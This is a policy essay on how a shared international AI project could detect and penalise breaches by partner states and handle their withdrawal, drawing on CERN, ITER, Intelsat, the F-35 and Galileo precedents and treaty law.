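A partner can pay late, leak the weights, train a rival model in secret, use the shared model for something the agreement forbids, or seize jointly owned assets. Each breach needs different evidence and a different response.

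| Breach | Best evidence | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | The project's bank account | A deadline, then fewer chip-hours |
| Leaked weights | Access logs and marked copies | Close the leaking site and change the keys |
| Secret outside training | Chip records, power use, staff who report it | Inspect, and stop sharing new methods |
| Forbidden use | Server logs, if the model runs centrally | Suspend the users responsible |
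| Seizure of shared assets | The seizure itself | Move the work to other sites |

Late payment is easy to prove and repair, so the penalty can be automatic. Leaks of model weights are harder to trace. The project can make tiny, harmless changes to the weights in each partner's copy, so that a leaked file identifies the partner it came from. But a thief with two partners' copies could find these marks by comparing the files, and further training might blur the marks. The marks also don't show whether the partner sold the file or lost it to hackers, which should greatly affect the penalty.

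If a partner runs its own copy of the model, the others may have nothing better than rumours of forbidden use.

Secret training is probably the hardest breach to prove. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, and many of its methods for finding hidden chips would also work between partners. These include tracking chip sales, monitoring electricity use, inspecting suspicious sites and encouraging whistleblowers. The agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At 10²¹ operations per chip per month, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the most the agreement would allow.

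Partners in a shared project are unlikely to accept such a strict limit, because most will have national data centres of their own. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 10,000 H100s for a month, which draw roughly 14 megawatts with cooling. A grid operator would notice that much power use at an empty warehouse. At a large, busy data centre, the partner could pause other work to keep total power use normal. Inspectors would need the centre's job records, and might need an employee to tell them which records were false.

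### From suspicion to appeal

Suppose an engineer reports that B, one of the partners, is training a large model without notifying the project. The report justifies an inspection but not a penalty, because false alarms can outnumber real breaches. In an invented example, a partner has a 2% chance of cheating in a given year, and monitoring catches 90% of cheats but also wrongly flags 5% of honest partners. Only about 27% of the partners it flags will be guilty. The same problem arises whenever cheating is rare.

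The inspectors should not work for the project's director, who may be reluctant to offend a large funder. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar separation inside a single AI project, with one team monitoring risks and another managing them. It also recommends preparing response plans for stolen weights and internal power grabs.

The accused partner should have to preserve its records at once and admit inspectors within about a week. Refusing should itself count as a breach, since otherwise a guilty partner's best option would be to keep inspectors out. A panel with no members from the accused partner or its accuser could then decide whether the accused partner broke the rules and publish its reasons to the partners. The panel could suspend the partner's access on fairly strong evidence but should require much stronger evidence to expel it.

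B then needs a chance to repair the breach. Handing the secret model to the project would be a better remedy than deleting it, because B would lose its advantage over its partners even if it kept a copy. A partner that leaked weights through carelessness could pay for better security. A state that has seized the machines should get days rather than months to return them, because it benefits from every delay.

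B should also be able to appeal to independent arbitrators. The agreement could put suspensions into effect immediately, so that B couldn't keep downloading new models for the months an appeal might take. It could delay expulsion and forfeiture until the appeal was over, because otherwise the project might sell B's shares and then find that B was innocent.

### The default law on breach

If the founding treaty has no rule on breach, Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) applies. It covers only a material breach, in which a state rejects the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Selling the model's weights to an outsider would almost certainly qualify, but one late payment hardly would.

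When a treaty has more than two parties, the article gives the others three options:

- If they are unanimous, they can suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- If the breach radically changes every party's position, any of them can suspend its own obligations.

The third option suits disarmament treaties, and an exclusivity clause works similarly. If B trains a rival model in secret, A can stop honouring its own promise not to train one. This removes A's disadvantage, but the project then has two rivals instead of one.

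Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would be a poor substitute for a proper breach procedure. A state that invokes it must give the others three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. The article doesn't determine who keeps the chips or the model weights, and the convention doesn't govern contracts with companies. The United States never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

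The founders can replace these rules, because the treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60. But a badly written clause could take away rights the partners would otherwise have.

### CERN's expulsion rule and ITER's procedure

Under CERN's founding convention, the Council can, by a two-thirds majority, expel a member that fails to fulfil its obligations. Each state has one vote, so even the largest contributor could not block its own expulsion alone. The convention does not require an inspection, a hearing or time to repair the breach. If members disagree about what the convention means and the Council cannot settle the dispute, it goes to the International Court of Justice unless they choose another method.

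An expelled state would also lose its claim on CERN's assets. If CERN closes down, only the states that are members at that time share what is left.

Late payers face a separate and much milder rule. A member loses its vote only once it owes more than this year's and last year's contributions combined. If its bill were €100 million a year, it could owe €200 million and still vote. The Council can let it keep voting even past that limit if reasons beyond its control prevented it from paying. In an AI project, a partner could help choose two or three models over those two years without paying for any of them.

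ITER's founding agreement sets out a detailed procedure for disputes but has no article on expulsion. Under the text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), members must first consult one another. If that fails, either side can ask the chair of ITER's Council to mediate, or a neutral member if the chair comes from one of the disputing parties. The mediator must hold a meeting within 30 days, finish within another 60, and then recommend a solution.

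Neither side has to accept the recommendation, and they can go to arbitration only if both agree. The ITER Organization's *Settlement of disputes* adds that national courts have no jurisdiction over the organisation. The members could not easily add an expulsion clause later, because every member must approve an amendment, including the state the others wanted to expel.

This procedure suits a dispute over a late magnet delivery better than one over secret training. B could use 10,000 H100s to complete three training runs of 10²⁵ operations each in the 90 days before the mediator reported. A shared AI project could keep the mediation but should stop sending B new weights and methods within days of a credible accusation.

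### Penalties in order of severity

Forethought's draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision but lists no penalties for members. The partners should agree beforehand on a scale of penalties and know which ones they can impose without the offender's help.

| Penalty, mildest first | Can the others impose it alone? |
|---|---|
| Loss of vote | Yes |
| No new model versions, methods or staff posts | Yes, unless the offender hosts the work |
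| Loss of access to the model and chips | Yes, on servers outside the offender's territory; not on its own copy |
| Fine | Only if the project already holds some of its money |
| Forfeited shares | Yes, if the register and assets are outside its territory |
| Expulsion | Yes on paper, but they may still need its machines or parts |
| Expulsion with return or deletion of the weights | No |

Losing its voting rights may not bother a partner much. The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011 because the organisation had admitted Palestine, and it lost its vote two years later. It rejoined only in 2023, when it owed more than $600 million. A small state that relies on its vote to protect its interests might respond faster.

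Fines work better if every partner pays a deposit when it joins. To deter a breach, the deposit multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed what the partner would gain. If secret training is worth €200 million to B and inspectors have an even chance of catching it, the deposit must be more than €400 million. Better inspection would allow a smaller deposit, and would probably cost governments less than a larger one.

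Partners may have a reason to find another partner in breach if they receive the shares it forfeits. Suppose A, B and C own 50%, 30% and 20% of a project. If A and C expel B and divide its shares in proportion to their own, A's portion rises to 71% and C's to 29%. A can then pass any decision that needs two thirds of the votes. The agreement should instead require that B's shares be kept out of the voting and sold to a new partner, with part of the price going to B.

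### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows that the holder of the shared property can act quickly, but the dispute can take a long time to end. Turkey joined the programme in 2002 and planned to buy up to 100 aircraft. Its companies made more than 900 components and did an estimated 6–7% of the industrial work, according to *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026).

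*US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey's F-35 Jet Transfer* (Manuel, 2026) reports that Turkey agreed in 2017 to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, for about $2.5 billion. American officials feared that Russia could use the system to gather information about the F-35. Deliveries began in July 2019, and the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme within days. *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (AINonline, 2019) reports that the United States suspended the training of Turkish pilots and mechanics, gave them until 31 July to go home, and ended Turkish staff's access to the programme office.

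The United States did not need Turkey's help to do this, because it also had the aircraft. Six F-35s that Turkey had paid for have stayed in the United States since 2019, according to Semafor's *'At a standstill': Türkiye's F-35 buy faces headwinds* (2026). Jennings reports in *USAF to take Turkish F-35s forfeited over Russian GBAD procurement* that the US Air Force was to take another six that were still to be built for Turkey.

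Replacing Turkish suppliers was much harder. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD: Relocating F-35 Supply Chain Costs Up to $600 Million* reports that the Pentagon planned to move their work elsewhere by March 2020, at a one-time cost of $500–600 million. Turkey stood to lose $9 billion of work over the life of the programme. GAO found that the programme had identified new sources for 1,005 Turkish parts but was not getting 15 key parts at the rate it needed. According to BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey's Exit*, an American official said that Turkish companies would keep supplying parts to avoid disruption until about 2022, nearly three years after the United States expelled Turkey from the programme.

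The two governments still disagree about money. In 2019 American officials were discussing whether to reimburse Turkey for its aircraft. President Erdoğan puts the sum at $1.4 billion. ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026) describes this as investment in the programme, while Daily Sabah's *Erdoğan tells Trump Türkiye paid for F-35s but jets never delivered* describes it as payment for the aircraft. The six stored aircraft, at roughly $90 million each, would account for only about $540 million, so the total probably includes other payments. An AI project could avoid this confusion by keeping separate accounts for development costs, chips and access to the model, with a refund rule for each.

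In December 2019 Congress made it harder for Turkey to return by banning transfers of the F-35 to the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye): Possible F-35 Sale and Sanctions Relief*, the executive can waive the ban 90 days after certifying that Turkey no longer has the S-400, has given credible assurances that it will not buy the system again, and has not acquired other Russian equipment that would put the F-35 at greater risk. The United States added sanctions a year after the ban.

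On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400s. Holland and Pamuk (2026), in *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*, report that American officials would first have to confirm the transfer. Turkey's defence minister wants to settle the matter before Democrats take control of Congress in early 2027. But even if the US government had certified Turkey's compliance that day, the 90-day wait would have lasted until 1 March. Newdick adds that nobody had announced a recipient or a date for the transfer, and the State Department said its position had not changed. Beyond the six aircraft, Turkey wants to rejoin the programme and buy all 100 on the original terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*.

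Removing Turkey from the F-35 programme kept the aircraft away from a Russian radar but failed to change Turkey's behaviour for at least seven years. Turkey insists that it met its obligations, and no independent tribunal has ruled on that claim. A shared AI project could do better by listing forbidden purchases in the founding agreement and specifying what a removed partner must do to return. Its members would also have to promise not to add conditions through their own legislatures, although the US Congress could still do so. Once members had distributed the model weights, they would have nothing comparable to the stored aircraft to withhold.

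### CERN and Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, so CERN's expulsion rule did not apply to it. CERN's *Council rules of procedure* allow the Council to grant observer status by a vote of two thirds of all member states. Russia also had a separate cooperation agreement with CERN. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council suspended its observer status and stopped new collaborations. The Council let existing work continue until the cooperation agreement expired on 30 November 2024.

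CERN's agreement with Russia ran for five years at a time and renewed automatically unless one side gave notice. The Council could therefore end it without proving that Russia had broken any of CERN's rules, which would have been difficult because invading Ukraine did not clearly breach an agreement on particle physics. A shared AI project could use the same kind of agreement with associate members and companies. Such an agreement would be riskier for full partners, who may hesitate to pay billions for a membership that the others can end without giving a reason.

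About 500 researchers at Russian institutes lost their access to CERN. Russia had been paying around 4.5% of the combined budget of the experiments at CERN's main collider, and had promised equipment worth about 40 million Swiss francs for the collider's upgrade. CERN and its partners had to cover the gap. The long notice period gave them time to replace Russian equipment and expertise, but it also let Russian institutes keep working at CERN for more than two and a half years after the invasion of Ukraine.

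CERN made two exceptions. Russian scientists who worked for institutes in other countries could stay, because the measure was based on employer, not nationality. CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is an international organisation, but Russia hosts it and pays most of its budget, so Ukraine objected strongly.

The first exception would suit an AI project, which would otherwise lose good engineers because of something their government did. The second would be much more dangerous. CERN publishes its results, so the Dubna institute gains little secret knowledge by staying, but a similar institute in an AI project could pass the model's weights to an excluded government.

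Russia remained a member of ITER after invading Ukraine and kept delivering components. The ITER agreement had no expulsion clause, and the other partners needed Russia's parts.

### A breach by the largest partner or the host

Suppose the United States hosts half of a shared project's machines, provides most of its money, and cuts its partners off from the model. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States could block any vote to enforce the rules. Under CERN's system, the others could expel it, but they would lose the machines on American territory and have to replace its money. If the United States had been paying 52/90 of the costs, the others would have to pay about 2.4 times as much as before to keep the same budget.

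A court ruling in the partners' favour might change little. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment. A ruling could still help the partners defend their countermeasures or persuade American companies and voters that their government was in the wrong.

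Article 60 looks more promising, because the offender has no vote. The other eight founders could unanimously end the treaty between themselves and the United States. But the draft's enforcement clause might override this right, since Article 60 gives way to a treaty's own provisions on breach. The eight could then be worse off than with no enforcement clause at all. One sentence preserving their rights under Article 60 would remove the doubt. A single ally of the United States among the eight could still block termination, so the agreement should require only, say, six of the eight to agree.

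Deposits would help only against smaller breaches. To deter an open seizure, which is certain to be detected, a deposit would have to exceed the full value of what the host seized. No government is likely to deposit that much if it expects the model to transform its economy.

The partners could also withhold something that the host needs. The F-35 programme found new sources for 1,005 Turkish parts but could not get 15 of them fast enough, and those 15 gave Turkey more potential leverage than all the rest. In an AI project, a partner that supplies a scarce component, or runs the only other site capable of serving the model, has more leverage than one that supplies a tenth of the ordinary chip time, which is easy to replace. That leverage declines as the host finds alternatives, so the partners would have to use it early.

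The most useful remedy would take effect without a vote. If a host denies any partner access for more than a week, the agreement could let the other partners stop their payments, use their key shares to restart the model elsewhere, and transfer the project's intellectual property to a new body that excludes the host. An arbitrator would only have to confirm that access had stopped. Had this clause covered the American order of June 2026, it would have taken effect twelve days before Fable 5 returned. The partners might well have preferred to negotiate during those twelve days, so the clause should make these steps optional.

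Such a clause works only if the partners already have a second site abroad, with an up-to-date copy of the encrypted weights and engineers who have practised the restart. Kill switches might delay the host while the partners get that site working.

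## How members have left earlier joint projects

A partner can also leave a shared project without breaking its rules. A new government may want to save money, or the partners may want different things from the same machine. If the founding agreement is a treaty that doesn't cover withdrawal, a few general rules of international law apply, though they weren't written for joint ventures.

### Treaties with no exit clause

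The United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for withdrawal as well as breach. Under Article 54, a state can leave on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties consent.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN replied that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed.

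A state probably has a stronger case for an implied right to leave when the treaty creates an organisation, because states join and leave organisations fairly often. But the partners could dispute that right for years, and meanwhile the departing state would not know whether it still owed its contributions.

A member that wants to leave might argue that circumstances have changed, but Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes this very difficult. The change must be one that the parties did not foresee, it must undermine an essential basis of their consent, and it must radically transform what they still have to do. An ordinary cost overrun would rarely qualify, because overruns are foreseeable in large science projects.

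Under Article 70, a state that lawfully leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but keeps any rights and debts the treaty had already created. It must therefore still pay any bills from before it left.

It is less clear whether a state's promise to protect the project's secrets survives its withdrawal. The promise could count as a duty that arose when the state received the secrets, and so survive, or as part of the treaty's continuing performance, and so end on the day the state leaves. The founding agreement should settle this expressly.

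### Four exit clauses

CERN, ITER and Intelsat all have exit clauses. So does the much newer Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter aircraft. The three governments signed its treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), in December 2023. The *Treaty Action Bulletin* (2025) lists Italy's ratification and the treaty's entry into force a year later.

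| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat (1973 terms) | GCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest notice | Seven years after the treaty took effect | Ten years after the treaty took effect | Any time | Any time, after consultation |
| Length of notice | One to two years | One to two years | Three months | Twelve months, unless the partners arrange otherwise |
| Money still owed | Contributions until exit | The whole construction share, plus a share of decommissioning if the reactor is operating | A share of contracts approved before notice | Commitments until exit, plus outstanding costs |
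| Shares and equipment | No payout | No payout; ITER keeps the equipment | The value of the share, paid over time | Not specified |
| Rights to technology | Results are public | Existing licences continue | Existing rights continue | Not specified; secrecy duties continue |
| May the host leave? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A state's withdrawal from CERN takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. The financial year ends on 31 December, so the notice period lasts between one and two years. A state that gave notice on 31 December 2026 would leave at the end of 2027. If it gave notice a day later, it would have to remain a member and keep paying until the end of 2028.

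CERN's members can also leave part of the organisation. Each state chooses which research programmes to join and pays only for those, provided it joins at least one of the basic ones. The Council can set a minimum term of participation in a programme, but it must also cap the programme's spending during that term. Any participating state can then veto a change to the term or the cap. This seems fair, because a state that cannot leave is protected from an open-ended bill.

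ITER is the hardest of the four to leave. Under its agreement (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), a member that withdraws still owes everything it promised towards construction. This makes sense because the members are building the reactor in pieces, and the others could not finish it with a piece missing. Members could not give notice until October 2017, ten years after the agreement took effect. The host, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), has to stay until the agreement expires or every party agrees to end it.

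The decommissioning rule gives members a financial reason to leave before the reactor starts. It requires a state that leaves while the reactor is operating to help pay for dismantling it, but does not require this of a state that leaves during construction. If dismantling cost €1 billion, a member with a 10% share could save €100 million by leaving shortly before the reactor started. It would also avoid the running costs, but would get no experiments in return for what it had already paid.

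A state that leaves ITER keeps the licences it already has, including free use of the project's inventions for fusion research. It must also continue to license its own contributions to the remaining members. The ITER agreement's intellectual property annex does not clearly give it rights to anything the project invents after it leaves.

Intelsat's members could leave with three months' notice. According to the text published by the United Nations, a member lost its vote as soon as it gave notice, so it could not obstruct decisions before it left. In return, it took on no new obligations. The United States could leave on the same terms, even though Intelsat had its headquarters in Washington.

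A telecommunications operator could also withdraw from Intelsat without its government. The government then had to take over the operator's role, name another operator, or withdraw too. An AI project with companies as members would need a similar rule, since a country's chosen company might go bankrupt or be sold to a foreign buyer.

The Republic of China, whose government had moved to Taiwan, withdrew under the three-month clause. It gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December. The People's Republic later joined in its place and declared the earlier Chinese signatures "illegal and null and void".

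GCAP's exit clause leaves the most important terms to be settled later. A government that wants to leave must first consult the others, then meet its commitments for the rest of the notice period. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office text, a separate arrangement sets out those commitments, and the parties assess whether the departing state has met them. If they disagree, the treaty provides only for more consultation. It does state that duties to protect classified information continue after withdrawal, a point Article 70 would leave in doubt.

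The treaty does not allocate ownership of the aircraft's technology or guarantee anyone a supply of parts. Each partner promises to support the others' exports as far as its laws and security allow, but that promise would end when the partner left. If Japan withdrew after designing part of the radar, for example, Britain and Italy might need its permission to sell the aircraft abroad. They would also need those exports more, because they would have lost Japan as a customer.

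The programme's headquarters is in Britain, where the treaty protects it from searches and confiscation. If Britain withdrew, the organisation would need a new agreement with Britain to keep that protection, or would have to move its headquarters to Italy or Japan.

### What leaving costs

The four clauses would produce very different bills for the same departure. In a hypothetical €10 billion project that takes twenty years to build, one partner pays 10%, or €50 million a year, and gives notice at the start of the thirteenth year. By then it has paid €600 million. The project has approved contracts that will cost another €1 billion, and its assets are worth €3 billion.

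| Terms | What the partner still pays | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | €100 million (two more years) | Nothing |
| ITER | €400 million (the rest of its construction share) | Nothing |
| Intelsat | €100 million (a tenth of the approved contracts) | €400 million over time, plus interest |
| GCAP | €50 million, plus any outstanding costs | Not specified |

Intelsat's figure of €300 million comes from its operating agreement, reprinted in Macau's official gazette, which multiplied the departing operator's share by the value of the assets. The operator still had to help pay for contracts approved before it gave notice, but Intelsat treated those payments as capital too and repaid them along with the rest. Intelsat could spread the repayment over the same period in which the remaining members would recover their own capital, so the departing operator became something like a lender.

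Intelsat could afford these terms because its satellites earned money from telephone companies and broadcasters. A laboratory has no such income, so its remaining members would have to buy out a departing state from their own budgets. Paying in instalments also protects the project if several members leave together. If members could demand full payment immediately, a rumour that one was leaving might make others hurry to leave too.

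Intelsat had a generous exit clause, but its members had little reason to leave because they could build their own systems after consulting the others, and many did. According to Forethought, domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat's richer members gradually lost interest without leaving, and in 2001 they privatised it.

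### Spain and CERN

Spain joined CERN in 1961, left at the end of 1968, mainly to save money, and rejoined in November 1983. CERN carried on without much difficulty. It built a much larger accelerator in the 1970s, which its physicists used to discover the W and Z particles in 1983.

When Spain left CERN, it had no realistic way to build a rival laboratory. Spanish physicists could still read about CERN's discoveries because it publishes its results, but they mostly lost the chance to plan experiments, and Spanish firms lost the chance to bid for contracts as members.

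CERN's convention makes returning harder than leaving. Every member has to agree to admit a new state. The Council must also charge latecomers a special contribution towards equipment the others have already paid for, and use the money to reduce the other members' bills. Without that charge, a state could leave whenever CERN started building an accelerator and return once the accelerator was ready to use. The Council sets the amount by a two-thirds vote, so it can charge less to a country it wants back.

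Austria came close to leaving CERN in 2009. Its science minister announced in May that the country would withdraw to save about €20 million a year for other research. Physicists protested, and the chancellor overruled the minister within two weeks. Withdrawing would not have saved money immediately, because a state that gave notice in 2009 had to pay until the end of 2010. A long notice period gives a government time to change its mind, and Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets it revoke its notice before the withdrawal takes effect.

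### The United States and ITER

The United States left ITER before the reactor was built. In 1992 it had signed a six-year agreement with the European Community, Japan and Russia to design one. Their design would have cost roughly $10 billion to build. Congress refused to pay for an extension of the design work, and the United States dropped out in 1998–99.

After the United States left ITER, the other three partners continued and redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much. President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin, and it signed the ITER agreement in 2006.

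The United States did fairly well by leaving ITER and rejoining later. It missed several years of design work but returned to a cheaper project with more partners sharing the cost. The remaining members took it back because they wanted American money and expertise. A small country that had left would probably have been less welcome. Under the 2006 agreement, leaving again would be much more expensive, because the United States would still owe its full share of construction costs.

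A ban on leaving does not guarantee payment, however. For the 2008 budget, the US government asked Congress for about $160 million for ITER, and Congress provided only about $10 million. The United States could not lawfully withdraw for another decade, so it remained a member and fell behind on its contribution. The other members could do very little except rearrange the schedule. The United States increased its payments again in later years.

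### Britain and Galileo

Britain lost access to the Public Regulated Service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, because it left the EU. The service is an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces, designed to resist jamming. Galileo's ordinary signal is open to anyone with a phone. Countries outside the EU can use the encrypted signal only under a special agreement, a rule that Britain had accepted as a member.

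Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, and British companies had done important work on its satellites and security. In 2018 the EU offered to negotiate access to the secure signal but would not let Britain continue to help develop the signal's most sensitive parts. Theresa May's government replied that it could not base military systems on technology it had not helped to secure, and withdrew from the secure service that November.

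When Britain left the EU, it did not get back the £1.2 billion it had put into Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. It had paid through the EU budget and the EU owned the satellites, so Britain had no share to sell. The government set aside £92 million to study a British alternative, which early estimates said would cost £3 billion to £5 billion, and abandoned the plan in September 2020. Britain's armed forces could still use the military signal of the American GPS, but Europe had built Galileo partly to avoid relying on GPS.

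The EU lost less. It moved a backup security centre from southern England to Spain and had to find other suppliers for some of the work. It could do both fairly easily because most of the system was elsewhere.

Galileo also shows how a state can lose its place in a shared project by leaving a different organisation. Britain left the satellite programme as a side effect of its 2016 vote to leave the EU. An AI project set up as an EU Joint Undertaking would carry the same risk, so its non-EU members should ask for a separate agreement that does not depend on their other ties to the EU.

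### France and the Eurofighter

France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain spent the early 1980s trying to agree on a joint fighter. France wanted a lighter aircraft that could land on its carriers, with the French manufacturer Dassault leading the design. The others wanted a heavier aircraft and a more even division of the work. In August 1985 Britain, West Germany and Italy decided to go ahead without France. Spain joined them a few weeks later, and their aircraft became the Eurofighter.

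France built the Rafale instead of the joint fighter. It could do so because Dassault already knew how to design a complete fighter and had begun work on a demonstrator, which flew in July 1986. The partners had not yet signed a development contract, so France owed no exit payment and left no equipment behind.

The split left both sides paying for duplicate development work. A French Senate report in 2013 put the cost of the Rafale programme at about €46 billion for a planned 286 aircraft, or €160 million each including development. The Rafale and the Eurofighter have also competed for the same customers ever since. India, for instance, chose the Rafale in 2012.

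France's decision to leave the Eurofighter project looks better now than in the 1990s. The Rafale entered service before the Eurofighter, and France can modify and sell it without the consent of three other governments. Whether that independence was worth the extra money depends on how much a government values it, and French governments have valued it very highly.

### Rivals, costs and return

| Departure | Could the leaver build a rival? | What happened to the project? | Who bore the cost? | Did the leaver return? |
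|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain from CERN, 1968 | No | It grew | The other members, which lost Spain's contributions | Yes, after about 15 years |
| United States from ITER, 1998–99 | It did not try | It continued with a cheaper design | The three remaining partners | Yes, after about four years |
| Britain from Galileo's secure service, 2018 | It planned one and gave up | It continued | Mostly Britain | No; any access would need an agreement with the EU |
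| France from the joint fighter, 1985 | Yes | It continued with four countries | Both sides | No |

In most of these cases, the departing state's own abilities mattered more than the exit clause. France could leave with little loss in 1985 because Dassault could build fighters without foreign partners. Britain had a capable space industry but not a complete navigation system, and its £1.2 billion of past contributions gave it no leverage once it was outside the EU.

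All four projects survived, partly because each still had several members and a reason to continue. Projects with two partners are much more fragile. In 1965 Britain and France agreed to develop a combat aircraft with adjustable wings. France withdrew in 1967, citing the cost, while the French company Dassault was developing a similar aircraft. The project collapsed, and Britain eventually built the Tornado with West Germany and Italy instead.

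Former members rejoined most easily at CERN and ITER, where the remaining members wanted the returning state's money and had few secrets to protect. Readmitting a state to a military project is harder because that state may have worked with a competitor after leaving.

The formal rules on rejoining differ less than these histories do. CERN, ITER and GCAP all require unanimity to admit a state, so one resentful member could keep a former partner out. Intelsat was more open. According to Forethought, its founders had agreed that the permanent terms must be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency.

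### The French, German and Spanish fighter

France and Germany are now having much the same argument as they had in 1985. They announced a new joint combat aircraft in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The aircraft would fly with drones and share data with them over a common network. Press estimates put the cost of the whole system at around €100 billion.

Dassault leads the work on the fighter, while Airbus represents Germany and Spain. Dassault wants the authority to choose suppliers and make design decisions, and argues that it cannot be responsible for an aircraft if its partners can outvote it. Airbus wants a more equal partnership, and German politicians do not want to pay for an aircraft that only a French company fully understands.

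Much of the quarrel concerns background IP. Dassault developed its flight-control technology over decades, largely on French programmes, and has resisted giving Airbus full access to it. The dispute delayed a contract worth about €3.2 billion for more than a year, until the companies signed it in December 2022. The partners then missed their end-of-2025 target for deciding on the next phase, building a flying demonstrator.

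In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly questioned whether Germany needed the same aircraft as France. France wants a fighter that can carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needs neither ability. Airbus indicated that it would support building two different fighters if the governments asked. The countries could still share the drones and the data network.

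A government can stop a fighter project like this one without using an exit clause. The partners approve the work in phases, so any of them can halt it by declining to sign the next contract. Paying in phases, as GCAP's partners also do, limits how much each government can lose. But each new phase reopens the argument about who leads, and by then the company with the most valuable technology has had several more years to work out whether it could build the fighter alone.

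## Leaving when the shared asset can be copied

A government that leaves a shared AI project can take a copy of the finished model, and its former partners still have theirs. This makes leaving much more attractive than in the French, German and Spanish fighter project, where a government that left today would still be many years from having an aircraft. Yet the main proposals for shared AI projects hardly discuss withdrawal. Abecassis and colleagues set no exit terms. Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so a member might have to argue for an implied right to leave under the Vienna Convention.

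The draft's rules for outsiders suggest what a former member might get. If Britain left and kept to the limit on large training runs, it would presumably count as a country in good standing. It could pay for access to some models and would get a free stake of about 0.07%, but it could no longer buy frontier chips. The draft doesn't settle whether Britain would keep the shares it had paid for.

### What a departing partner can take

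The founders have five main options, some of which they could combine.

| The leaver gets | What the others risk | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A hidden copy | That its accounts and key share no longer work |
| Paid access | Distillation | Its requests, because the model runs on the project's servers |
| A frozen copy | Resale, leaks and further training | Open sales, but very little private use |
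| A frozen copy with limits on use | The same, if the limits fail | Declared chips and training records |
| Payment for its share | Paying for a model that the leaver secretly keeps | The value of the chips and buildings |

Giving a departing partner nothing works well if the project has always run the model centrally, because the project can close that partner's accounts and replace that partner's share of the key. But if the partner already has a usable copy, the rule mainly punishes honest partners, because one that deletes its copy ends up worse off than one that hides it. The rule would also be harsh on a country whose hospitals use the model, so the project should keep serving those hospitals for a year or so while they change supplier.

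Paid access lets the project limit the number of requests and look for signs of distillation. But a departing government won't want its former partners reading its ministries' questions, and the more privacy it gets, the harder distillation is to detect. The project could also raise the price or cut off the service, which is the dependence that Abecassis and colleagues wanted to escape. The departing government should ask for a fixed term and a price no higher than other outsiders pay.

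A partner that keeps a frozen copy of the model, without later improvements, has more independence. The copy's value depends heavily on how good the freely available models are. Abecassis and colleagues noted in 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by only three months in some abilities. If the gap is that small, a copy of even a frontier model will soon be little better than a free download, and the other partners lose little by letting the departing partner keep it. They have more to fear if the model has a dangerous skill that open models lack. The departing partner could also study its copy for ways around the safeguards, and some of these might work on the project's newer models.

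Limits on use could forbid a departing member from reselling the model, using it for military work or training it further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a sealed chip that might enforce some of these limits because it could only run a model. The memory holding the weights could be written only once, so the departing member couldn't train the model further. Nobody has yet shown how to limit how much the model's answers reveal about its weights, and the agenda lists this as a research need.

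Until such hardware exists, inspectors could look for forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The operator would hand over a full record of a training run, and a data centre that both sides trust would rerun parts of the training to check whether they produced the snapshots. This could show whether a supposedly new model started from the shared one. Scher and Thiergart thought the snapshot feature would take one to five years to develop. It would not detect training on chips that the leaver had hidden.

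If the partners instead pay the leaver for its share, the payment should exclude anything it keeps. Suppose a project has chips worth €600 million and a model worth €1 billion, and a partner with a 10% share leaves with a copy of the model. Paying it €160 million would mean buying its share of a model it still has. A payment of €60 million, for its share of the chips alone, would be fairer.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

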